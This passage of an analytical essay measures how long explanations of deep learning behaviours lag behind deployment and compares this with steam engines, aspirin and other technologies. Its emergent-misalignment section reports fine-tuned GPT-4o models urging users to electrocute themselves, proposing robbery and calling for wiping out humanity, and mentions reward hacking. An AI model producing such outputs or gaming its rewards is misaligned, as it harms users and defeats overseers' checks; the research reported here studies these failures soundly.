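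This is the clearest case of theory producing a method that works, but Simon and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't fully explain why the best settings stabilise at quite modest widths. The mathematics concerns infinitely wide networks, while the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its dataset. Later studies suggest that a few summary statistics of the network stabilise quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. Researchers have also extended the method from width to depth.

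### Scaling laws

Scaling laws fall in between, because developers had a formula before they built the models it helped to plan, but nobody had derived it. For models of one design, the loss on new text approximately follows

loss = A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, and A and b are constants fitted to smaller models. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. With an invented exponent of b = 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^10, or about 1,000 times the compute. If b were 0.05, halving it would take about a million times the compute, so a developer has good reason to measure the exponent before paying for a large run.

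Hestness and colleagues reported such curves in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted them for language models in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 went on sale. The fitted formula describes and forecasts the loss without giving a mechanism. It predicts how well a model will generalize to similar text, even though researchers don't agree on why it generalizes.

Reasons for a power law are easy to think of. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + b). If models learn the most common skills first, a model with N skills will lack the skill it needs in a share of cases roughly proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. Other proposed explanations start from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or from superposition.

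All of these can produce the right shape, so we can't use the shape to tell which is correct. A much better test would be to predict the exponent from the data and the network's design before training any models. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably do this in realistic settings, although work from 2026 has made a start. The exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training method, in which case a theory of the data alone won't be enough.

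### How much theory is there in 2026?

Simon and colleagues are optimistic. They argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, which would describe how averages such as the loss change during training, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Networks with purely linear layers, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
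- Very large networks become easier to analyse as their size goes to infinity.
- Simple formulas such as scaling laws fit measurements of real networks.
- Researchers can work out how some settings should change with model size, as in μP.
- Networks with different designs often behave alike. Two kinds of diffusion model generate nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

In one of their examples, measurement and theory worked together. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that when a network trains on all of its data at once, the greatest curvature of its loss usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. In the one-weight example above, the factor reaches −1 at this curvature, and training is about to diverge. The next year, Damian and colleagues explained that the curvature stops there because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. For realistic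 networks, no one has yet explained why the curvature rises in the first place.

But Simon and colleagues also concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that developers found most of their methods by trial and error. Critics were already comparing this to alchemy in 2017. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why Adam beats plain gradient descent at training large language models, even though many companies depend on Adam.

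The April 2026 forum posts are more sceptical. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* concludes that nothing has replaced the guarantees that failed in 2016 and 2019. In a review of Simon and colleagues' paper, the same author argued that learning mechanics had mostly explained results that were already known, and that engineers hadn't found it useful for language models. The author considered μP the main exception, but thought a toy model or plain experiment could have produced it.

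A few days later, the author partly retracted this after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks. μP grew out of earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, though it had looked like one brilliant researcher's achievement. It was therefore evidence of a research tradition whose predictions had held up in practice. The author still thought the field was far from an established theory of why large networks generalize and which features they learn.

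After that correction, the two sides disagree more about how much to expect from the results than about the results themselves. Both accept that theory has helped developers choose some settings. Neither claims that theory can explain what a particular language model has learned, and Simon and colleagues leave most of that work to interpretability.

### The dates

For a training method, the phenomenon to explain is that it works. The lag for generalization runs in calendar years from 2013, the estimate used earlier for the first products built on deep image networks. Batch normalization came into commercial use between 2015 and 2018, so its lag is an upper limit. The lag for diffusion models starts with the public release of Stable Diffusion, and the lag for scaling laws starts with the sale of GPT-3. μP has no firm deployment date, because a finished product doesn't show how its developer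 chose the learning rate.

| Method | Event | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large networks | Deployment | about 2013 | – |
| | Description of the puzzle, and a mechanism for linear models (Zhang and colleagues) | November 2016 | +3 |
| | Agreed explanation of generalization | None by December 2026 | at least +13 |
| Batch normalization | Method, with an explanation that is probably wrong (Ioffe and Szegedy) | February 2015 | – |
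| | Test against that explanation, and partial evidence for another (Santurkar and colleagues) | May 2018 | at most +3.3 |
| Diffusion models | Method derived from theory | March 2015 | −7.4 |
| | High-quality images (Ho and colleagues) | June 2020 | −2.2 |
| | Deployment (Stable Diffusion) | August 2022 | – |
| | Prediction of what trained models generate, partial | 2024 to 2025 | +2 to +3 |
| Scaling laws | Description (Hestness and colleagues) | December 2017 | −2.5 |
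| | Forecast of a language model's loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | January 2020 | −0.4 |
| | Deployment (GPT-3) | June 2020 | – |
| | Reliable prediction of the exponent from theory | None by December 2026 | at least +6.5 |
| μP | Theory (Yang and Hu) | 2021 | – |
| | Test on transformers (Yang and colleagues) | 2022 | – |
| | Deployment | Not established | – |

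## What do the cases show side by side, and are they a fair sample?

The table below lists the lags in years. It omits grokking and μP because neither has a firm deployment date. An asterisk marks a result that covers only part of the phenomenon or only an artificial setting, and a dash means there is no firm date.

| Case | Deployment | Description | Small-model mechanism | Tested mechanism | Forecast |
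|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | about 2013 | 0 | +1 | +6* | +11* |
| Generalization of large networks | about 2013 | +3 | +3* | at least +13 | – |
| Batch normalization | 2015 to 2018 | 0 or below | – | at most +3.3* | – |
| In-context learning | June 2020 | 0 | +1.5 | at most +3.1* | +5.4* |
| Emergent abilities | June 2020 | 0* | +6.0* | at least +6.5 | at most +2.8* |
| Scaling laws | June 2020 | −2.5 | – | at least +6.5 | −0.4 |
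| Diffusion models | August 2022 | −2.2 | −7.4 (theory) | – | +2 to +3* |
| Reward hacking | by October 2023 | −1.0* | −6.8* | +2 to +3* | −1.0* |

Someone had usually described the phenomenon by the time of deployment. This is unsurprising for in-context learning and emergent abilities, because the company that sold the model also published the measurements. Generalization is the exception, because products had relied on it for about three years before anyone showed how badly the standard theory failed to explain it.

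Researchers identified mechanisms in small models anywhere from seven years before deployment to six years after. The early cases are diffusion models, which researchers built from a theory, and reward hacking, which economists already knew in another form.

None of the cases had a tested mechanism before deployment. The shortest lag between deployment and a tested mechanism is two to three years, and all four completed lags have caveats.

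The only early forecast without a caveat is of a language model's loss. Nobody can yet reliably forecast a new model's few-shot accuracy, its new abilities or how often it will cheat, so those lags are at least 6.5, 6.5 and 3.2 years and still growing. Companies releasing these systems could typically measure the behaviour but had no tested explanation for it.

### A fast case: emergent misalignment

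Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after someone trains a model on a narrow bad task. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and OpenAI had tested a mechanism for it by June.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). When the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of this misbehaviour disappeared. The code alone therefore can't be the cause, and what it implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

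Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the group had registered in advance. The lower figure is fairer because the group picked the eight questions afterwards for the interesting behaviour they brought out, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

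In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write bad answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuning on any one of these sets was enough. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

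They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer. It gave them 2.1 million features, each a direction in the model's activations.
2. They ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it would misbehave, and subtracted the most promising ones from the misaligned models to see whether they would recover.

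The third step uses a simple sum:

new activation = old activation + strength × feature direction

A negative strength subtracts the feature. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

Ten features had strong effects both when added and when subtracted. The most powerful, called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

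The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

This was an intervention in a model already on sale, so it meets the standard for a tested mechanism. It also produced an early warning, because the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The same study fixed the misaligned model by training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

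Wang and colleagues concede that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what behaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and could compare a model before and after brief training. They also had GPT-4o's weights, which outsiders lacked.

### What later studies changed

The effect was less general than it had seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it under both random seeds. Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, when the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early is another partial fix. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight models, but their largest had 70 billion weights, so they couldn't test for a threshold at 200 billion.

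The cause is also in dispute. The persona account has some strong support. Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-weight model before any bad training. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In this model, the security-course version of the code also produced at least as much misalignment as the plain insecure version, contrary to the original result.

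In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) controlled misalignment with single features in four open models and traced those features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The form of the training examples apparently matters as well as their content.

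Training data can have this effect without being malicious. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences 4.5% of the time. If the effect comes from strengthening a villainous persona, it is harder to see why harmless preferences would cause it.

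Some of the apparent ease of repair may also come from the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) retrained a misaligned model on good financial advice, and it recovered within 40 examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

Other researchers have added to the persona account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes protective features that can restore good behaviour but do little to cause bad behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. In November 2026,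 Domingues and colleagues wrote that the reason for such broad generalization "remains open", because each explanation rests on different models and data.

The first report of emergent misalignment already described it, and a tested mechanism followed 0.3 years later. A partial forecast came 1.3 years after the first report, when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted alignment scores from a model's activations before the narrow training. After 1.8 years, researchers still haven't agreed on a cause.

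The deployment date is debatable because the misaligned models were experiments. But the GPT-4o that customers used was susceptible, and the version that Schreiber and Goldstein tested dates from August 2024. The lag from that date to a tested mechanism is at least 0.9 years.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Three of the seven lags in the tested-mechanism column are unfinished. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. If a study ends before some patients fall ill, the researchers know only that those patients' delays are longer than the time observed. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that leaving such patients out makes delays look too short. One remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished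 case for as long as anyone has observed it. Each time an explanation arrives, we multiply the share still unexplained by

1 − (cases explained at that lag ÷ cases still under observation just before it)

Taking 2.5 years for reward hacking, the midpoint of its range, gives:

| Lag in years | Case explained, at least in part | Cases under observation | Share still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Reward hacking | 7 | 86% |
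| 3.1 | In-context learning | 6 | 71% |
| 3.3 | Batch normalization | 5 | 57% |
| 6 | Adversarial examples | 4 | 43% |

The share falls below half at six years, so the median lag is six years. If we had dropped emergent abilities, scaling laws and generalization, the median of the remaining four cases would have been 3.2 years. The lags for in-context learning and batch normalization are upper limits, but shortening them wouldn't change the six-year median.

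Other choices do change the median. The evidence on reward hacking comes from fairly small models on an artificial task, so a stricter reader might count reward hacking as still unexplained after 3.2 years. The share of cases still unexplained after six years is then 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 51%. Because this share never falls below half, we know only that the median is longer than six years. If an explanation must cover the whole cause, none of the seven cases has been explained, and there is no median.

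Adding emergent misalignment instead lowers the median from 6 years to 3.3, because it has the shortest lag whichever starting date we use. Since one case, chosen because it was fast, can change the median this much, a median from so few cases is weak evidence. The method also assumes that the unfinished cases are no harder to explain than the others were at the same age, which is doubtful for generalization.

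### Which cases become famous

A puzzle that lasts for years attracts more papers than one solved in a month. Suppose ten puzzles appear every year, and researchers solve nine of them in one year and the tenth in nine years. The average lag is 1.8 years. At any moment, though, nine quick puzzles are open, along with nine slow ones, one from each of the past nine years. A sample of the puzzles open at that moment would have an average lag of five years.

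Fame is also a poor guide to practical importance. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 7,272 citations, by June 2025, to the papers that introduced grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, but they argue that none of the three matters much in practice. Double descent usually doesn't appear when developers use standard safeguards against overfitting. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a small one that could learn just as well alone, but nobody has a practical way to find the small network before training the large one. Jonathan Frankle, who co-wrote the lottery ticket paper, has since said that people shouldn't be working on it as a research area.

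These effects make typical lags look longer than they are. But the table can't include behaviours that nobody has noticed, and those may have the longest lags. Kaplan–Meier can't correct for this, because it handles cases whose end is unknown, not cases that are missing from the data.

### Which dates the public can see

Journals also add delays. The paper on emergent misalignment came out as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* eleven months later, in January 2026. OpenAI announced its explanation in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) on 18 June 2025, while *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. Judging by journal and conference dates alone, the problem would seem to have been documented only after OpenAI had explained it. Using preprint dates avoids this error, but preprints still appear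 months after the discoveries they report.

Companies also know things they haven't published. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal tests. It recommended suicide in response to some users' harmless questions about problems in their lives. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this because they had no access to the model. A lag calculated from public dates is too long if the company explained the behaviour privately before publishing, and too short if its staff relied on the system for months before customers got it.

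Some dates would be disputed even if every document were public, as the deployment dates of reward hacking and adversarial examples are. For grokking, the explanation is disputed. In March 2026 Truong and colleagues offered their formula for the delay, but the weights in their experiments shrank about 40% faster than the theory predicted. Three months later, *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) proposed that a network fits its examples quickly and simplifies its internal structure much more slowly, but cautioned that a single grokking curve isn't enough to confirm this.

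### Are the lags shrinking?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time from deployment to explanation across deep learning. The closest studies measure how far evaluations trail behind new models.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 papers. For each paper that named a model, it measures the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 in spring 2026. Part of this rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets a year older every year. If the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, the average would have reached about 33 months. Unfinished explanation lags grow in the same way, so a rising average among them wouldn't mean that researchers were getting slower.

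*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in papers on medicine, law, coding, education and science lagged in capability rather than age. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. Among the papers that did, the gap was only 3.5 points.

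The explanation lags, by contrast, seem to be getting shorter. The time from first report to tested mechanism was 5.4 years for adversarial examples in deep networks, about 3.2 for in-context learning and 0.3 for emergent misalignment. But a phenomenon first reported in February 2025 can't have taken more than 1.8 years to explain, so recent cases are bound to look fast if we count only the explained ones. Charniga and colleagues describe a related bias in growing epidemics, where recent infections make up much of the data and only the short delays have had time to end. Any growth in the number of new phenomena would bias the explanation lags in the same way.

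A fairer test gives every case the same amount of time:

| Phenomenon | First report | What researchers had 1.8 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples in deep networks | December 2013 | The linearity account and practical adversarial training |
| In-context learning in GPT-3 | May 2020 | A Bayesian theory, and induction heads in small models |
| Grokking | January 2022 | A circuit for addition, a theory with successful predictions, and ways to shorten the delay |
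| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Features tested in GPT-4o, partial fixes and several rival explanations |

In all four cases, researchers had a plausible mechanism within two years, but they had tested one inside a deployed model only for emergent misalignment. Better tools probably helped, since sparse autoencoders let OpenAI search millions of features in a model it was already selling. But this is a single case, and its explanation is still recent. The linearity account of adversarial examples also looked convincing when it was this recent, and experiments didn't show how much of the cause lay in the data until 2019.

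## Is deep learning unusual among technologies?

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued in December 2017 that most technologies were in use several years before they were understood, which would make deep learning's lag less remarkable. He was replying to a talk that had called machine learning alchemy. History partly supports him, though several of his examples are weaker than he suggested.

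### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google gave the talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where he and Ben Recht had won an award for an older paper. The comparison to alchemy was partly a compliment, because Rahimi credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines. But he said they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he objected to building systems that "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue" on alchemy.

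LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering artifacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this happens because theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the demand for theory had already done harm by leading researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

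In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up the field. He wrote that the problem was teaching rather than theory, because researchers talk about models as a whole and newcomers can't see what each part contributes. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun liked that idea but doubted that simple theorems exist for neural networks in particular, just as no general formula exists for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

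In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that the rigor they wanted was mainly better experiments, and that they were asking for "more effort in justification, not less invention". One of their examples was batch normalization. Five months later, Santurkar and colleagues tested its accepted explanation with a noise experiment, which was very much the kind of test Rahimi and Recht had in mind.

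The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly start where it is well lit and work outwards. Much of the research on small models follows this plan, with mixed results, as the work on induction heads showed.

The two sides therefore roughly agreed on what researchers should do. We can check LeCun's historical claim separately. He had softened it by June 2018, when *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2018) gave much the same examples under the heading "Technology drives & motivates Science (and vice versa)".

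### LeCun's examples by date

The spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey offered a telescope to the Dutch government in 1608, Galileo built his own in 1609, and Johannes Kepler explained how combined lenses magnify in a book published in 1611. That is a shorter gap than Yann LeCun suggested in a 2019 lecture, when he argued that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics (Harvard Magazine, *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics*, 2019). Kepler didn't have the exact law of refraction, which Descartes published in 1637. He used a rule of thumb that the angle shrinks by a third when light enters glass at up to about 30° from the perpendicular. At 30° the rule gives 20°, and the exact law gives about 19.5°. That was accurate enough for Kepler to design a better telescope, with two convex lenses, in the same book.

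The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, and the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum:

force = (pressure outside − pressure inside) × piston area

Scientists had understood air pressure since the 1640s, so the reason the piston moved was no mystery. They didn't know how much work a given amount of heat could do. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern form,

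largest share of heat turned into work = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 kelvin and a condenser at 313, the limit is 16%. Carnot got this far while believing that heat was a fluid that engines never use up, and Rudolf Clausius corrected the theory in 1850.

James Watt's separate condenser of 1765, which saved a great deal of fuel, came between the two. Watt knew Joseph Black, who had measured the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam, and people sometimes credit the condenser to Black's theory. Watt denied that the theory had suggested it, but said that Black's knowledge and way of doing experiments had helped him a lot.

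The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and sold an aeroplane to the US Army in 1909. Their early gliders had produced much less lift than the published figures promised, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They used the formula

lift = k × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

where the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers generally took k to be 0.005 (in pounds, miles per hour and square feet), but the Wrights' data pointed to about 0.0033. Their 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour, with a coefficient of 0.5, the lift is 0.0033 × 900 × 510 × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds, roughly the weight of the machine and its pilot. The old value of k would have promised about 1,150.

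This was a fitted formula without a mechanism, much like a scaling law. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 supplied the mechanism by deriving lift from the circulation of air around an idealised, infinitely long wing. Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory to finite wings in 1918. The Wrights managed without this theory, but they had excellent measurements. Prandtl's theory also bears on LeCun's doubt about simple theorems, because designers found the approximation very useful even though nobody had a general solution to the equations of fluid flow.

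The computer is a poor example. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine mathematically in 1936, years before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one.

### Aspirin and the level of explanation

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, after tests on animals, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. In 1763, Edward Stone, an English clergyman, had already described what such compounds do, reporting that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about 50 people.

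*From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) dates the explanation to 1971, when John Vane's team showed that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenases. The body needs these enzymes to make prostaglandins, signalling molecules involved in pain and inflammation. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how Majerus and colleagues used radioactively labelled aspirin in the mid-1970s to find that part of the molecule attaches permanently to the enzyme. In 1995 another group published the structure of the modified enzyme, which showed how the attached piece obstructs the channel that the enzyme's raw material must enter. The lag is 72 years if explaining aspirin means identifying its target, and 96 if it means showing how aspirin stops the target from working.

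Vane's explanation was good enough for designing new drugs. Aspirin irritates the stomach, where one form of the enzyme, COX-1, is active, so companies developed drugs that block only the other form, COX-2. Although researchers had tested the mechanism, they failed to predict that these drugs would increase heart attacks and strokes, and companies withdrew most of them. The likely reason for the increase is that the drugs block COX-2, which helps blood vessels make a substance that prevents clotting, but don't block COX-1, which helps platelets make one that promotes it.

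### When science came first

LeCun pointed out that radio preceded information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s, about ten years before Guglielmo Marconi's company sent its first paid message. Users still ran into a surprise in 1901, when Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic, although radio waves should travel in nearly straight lines. Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed in 1902 that a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere reflects the waves, and Edward Appleton confirmed this in the 1920s.

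The laser depends on stimulated emission, in which light makes an excited atom give off more light of the same kind. Albert Einstein predicted this in 1917, and the first laser ran in 1960. Chemists discovered nuclear fission unexpectedly in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks, long before any power station used it. The theory didn't prevent every surprise. In 1944 a large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down on its own soon after starting, because a fission product was absorbing neutrons. Physicists identified the product within days because they already knew that fission products could do this.

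The table counts lags in the same way as the earlier sections.

| Technology | First outside use | What the explanation covered | Explanation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 1608 | Magnification, with an approximate rule | 1611 | +3 |
| | | Exact law of refraction | 1637 | +29 |
| Steam engine | 1712 | Force on the piston | 1640s | about −65 |
| | | Limit on the work from heat | 1824 | +112 |
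| Radio | 1898 | Electromagnetic waves | 1865 | −33 |
| | | Reception across an ocean (proposed) | 1902 | +4 |
| Aspirin | 1899 | The enzymes it blocks | 1971 | +72 |
| | | How it blocks them | 1995 | +96 |
| Aeroplane | 1909 | Lift of an idealised wing | 1906 | −3 |
| | | Lift of a wing of real length | 1918 | +9 |
| Nuclear power | 1954 | Fission | 1939 | −15 |
| Laser | 1961 | Stimulated emission | 1917 | −44 |

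For three of these technologies, the lag is negative or positive depending on what the explanation has to cover, so "artifacts precede theory" and "science precedes technology" can both be true of the same machine.

### Studies that counted

Neither list of examples can show what happens "almost always", because anyone can add to either one. In the 1960s, two US government studies tried counting instead, by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them.

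*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined 20 weapons and other military systems and identified 710 research events, each a new idea and the first work to test it. Over 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem, which fits LeCun's view of what motivates researchers. Only a handful of events came from basic science. Results from basic research aimed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach a system, and some results from undirected research took 20 years or more.

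But the teams had about three months per system and looked only at work since the Second World War, so they would have missed any older science. They also counted every event equally, even though one of the few from basic science was the transistor.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins, as far back as the 1850s, of five innovations, including the video tape recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill. About 70% of the events it found were research with no practical mission, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For magnetic ferrites, a material used in computer memory, the events ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

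Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. The defence study found that 95% of the knowledge used came from research supported by the Department of Defense, and the science foundation's study found that undirected science lay behind everything it examined. They probably disagreed largely because they covered different time spans. Both studies also started from successes, and neither recorded when people learned why something worked. An event in these studies could be a new material that worked for reasons nobody knew.

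Later researchers used citations to measure how far patents are from science. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million scientific articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61% of patents connect back to some article, typically in two to four steps. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) used the same measure and found that patents closer to science tend to be worth more.

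This is good evidence that much technology draws on earlier research, but a scientific article doesn't have to contain a correct explanation. A patent citing Ioffe and Szegedy's paper on batch normalization would be one step from science, even though the paper's explanation is probably wrong. By this measure, deep learning looks highly scientific.

Medicine comes closest to having a count of products that lack an explanation. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require a known mechanism for approval, and gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues (2012) put the share of approved drugs without a well-defined mechanism at up to 18%. The share may be similar for newer kinds of treatment. In *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues (2024) examined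 the 27 treatments made from living human cells that the agency had approved by February 2024. The official documents describe the mechanism as unknown or not established for at least four of them, and for two others they call it "proposed" or say what it is "believed" to be.

### What is ordinary and what differs

People often sell things that they can measure well but explain only in part. Explanations of deep learning don't look slow to arrive, either. The median time to a tested mechanism, a rough estimate of about six years, is far shorter than the lags for aspirin or the theory of heat engines.

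Deep learning differs from some earlier technologies in how fast a new method reaches the public. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech recognition system used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing the benefit. Image recognition took only months in 2013. By contrast, only about a hundred Newcomen engines existed some 20 years after the first one. Neural networks haven't always spread so quickly, though. LeCun's 2018 slides describe one that read cheques for banks from 1996 and processed an estimated 10% to 20% of US cheques in the early 2000s. If that network counts as the first deployment, the puzzle of why networks generalize is 17 years older than the dates in the earlier tables imply.

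Deep learning products also change faster. The aspirin Vane explained in 1971 was the same compound Bayer had sold in 1899, so his explanation applied to every tablet. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-3 several times when Yin and Steinhardt compared attention heads in 2025.

Technologies also differ in how many uses they have. Newcomen's engines mostly pumped water out of mines, and regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but people use one language model for translation, programming, medical questions and company. It may behave unexpectedly in any of these uses. Giving a single date for when a technology was explained makes some sense for a wing, but each behaviour of a chatbot would have its own date.

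Experiments, on the other hand, are much easier in deep learning. Vane couldn't record every molecule in a patient or run the same patient again with one enzyme removed. Researchers with a model's weights can do the equivalent in an afternoon, which helps explain how OpenAI found and tested a mechanism for emergent misalignment within months. The advantage is smaller for researchers without the weights, and for questions that require retraining a very large model.

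Results from these experiments may also be harder to reuse. Rahimi and Recht point out in their addendum that developers adjust a network's design until gradient descent trains it well. A different method that lowers the training error faster can then do worse on new data, because the design suits gradient descent. The Wrights could measure a small wing by itself and use the result in a full-sized aeroplane. In deep learning, a finding about one component may hold only for networks that developers have tuned the same way.

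## Does safe deployment need an explanation?

Products that nobody could fully explain have sometimes proved safe and sometimes not. Some people think good tests and rules are enough to make them safe. Others think that relying on products without knowing why they work leads to problems later, that developers can learn what goes wrong only by releasing systems, or that the first serious failure of a very capable AI could be impossible to recover from.

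### Steam boilers and drug trials

Steam boilers are the best example of tests and rules working. Manufacturers sold high-pressure boilers long before anyone properly understood why they burst (Thomson, 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*). In the United States, 159 boilers exploded in 1880, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In March 1881, *Scientific American* reported a toll of 259 dead and 555 injured.

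*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) measured the effects of two safety laws on American steamboats. The 1838 law required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for them, and boat owners paid the inspectors for each visit. This law had no measurable effect. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service, which tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. The law also required safety valves and let inspectors license engineers.

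| Year | Explosions per million person-miles | Expected from the trend before the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0022 | 0.0095 |
| 1860 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |

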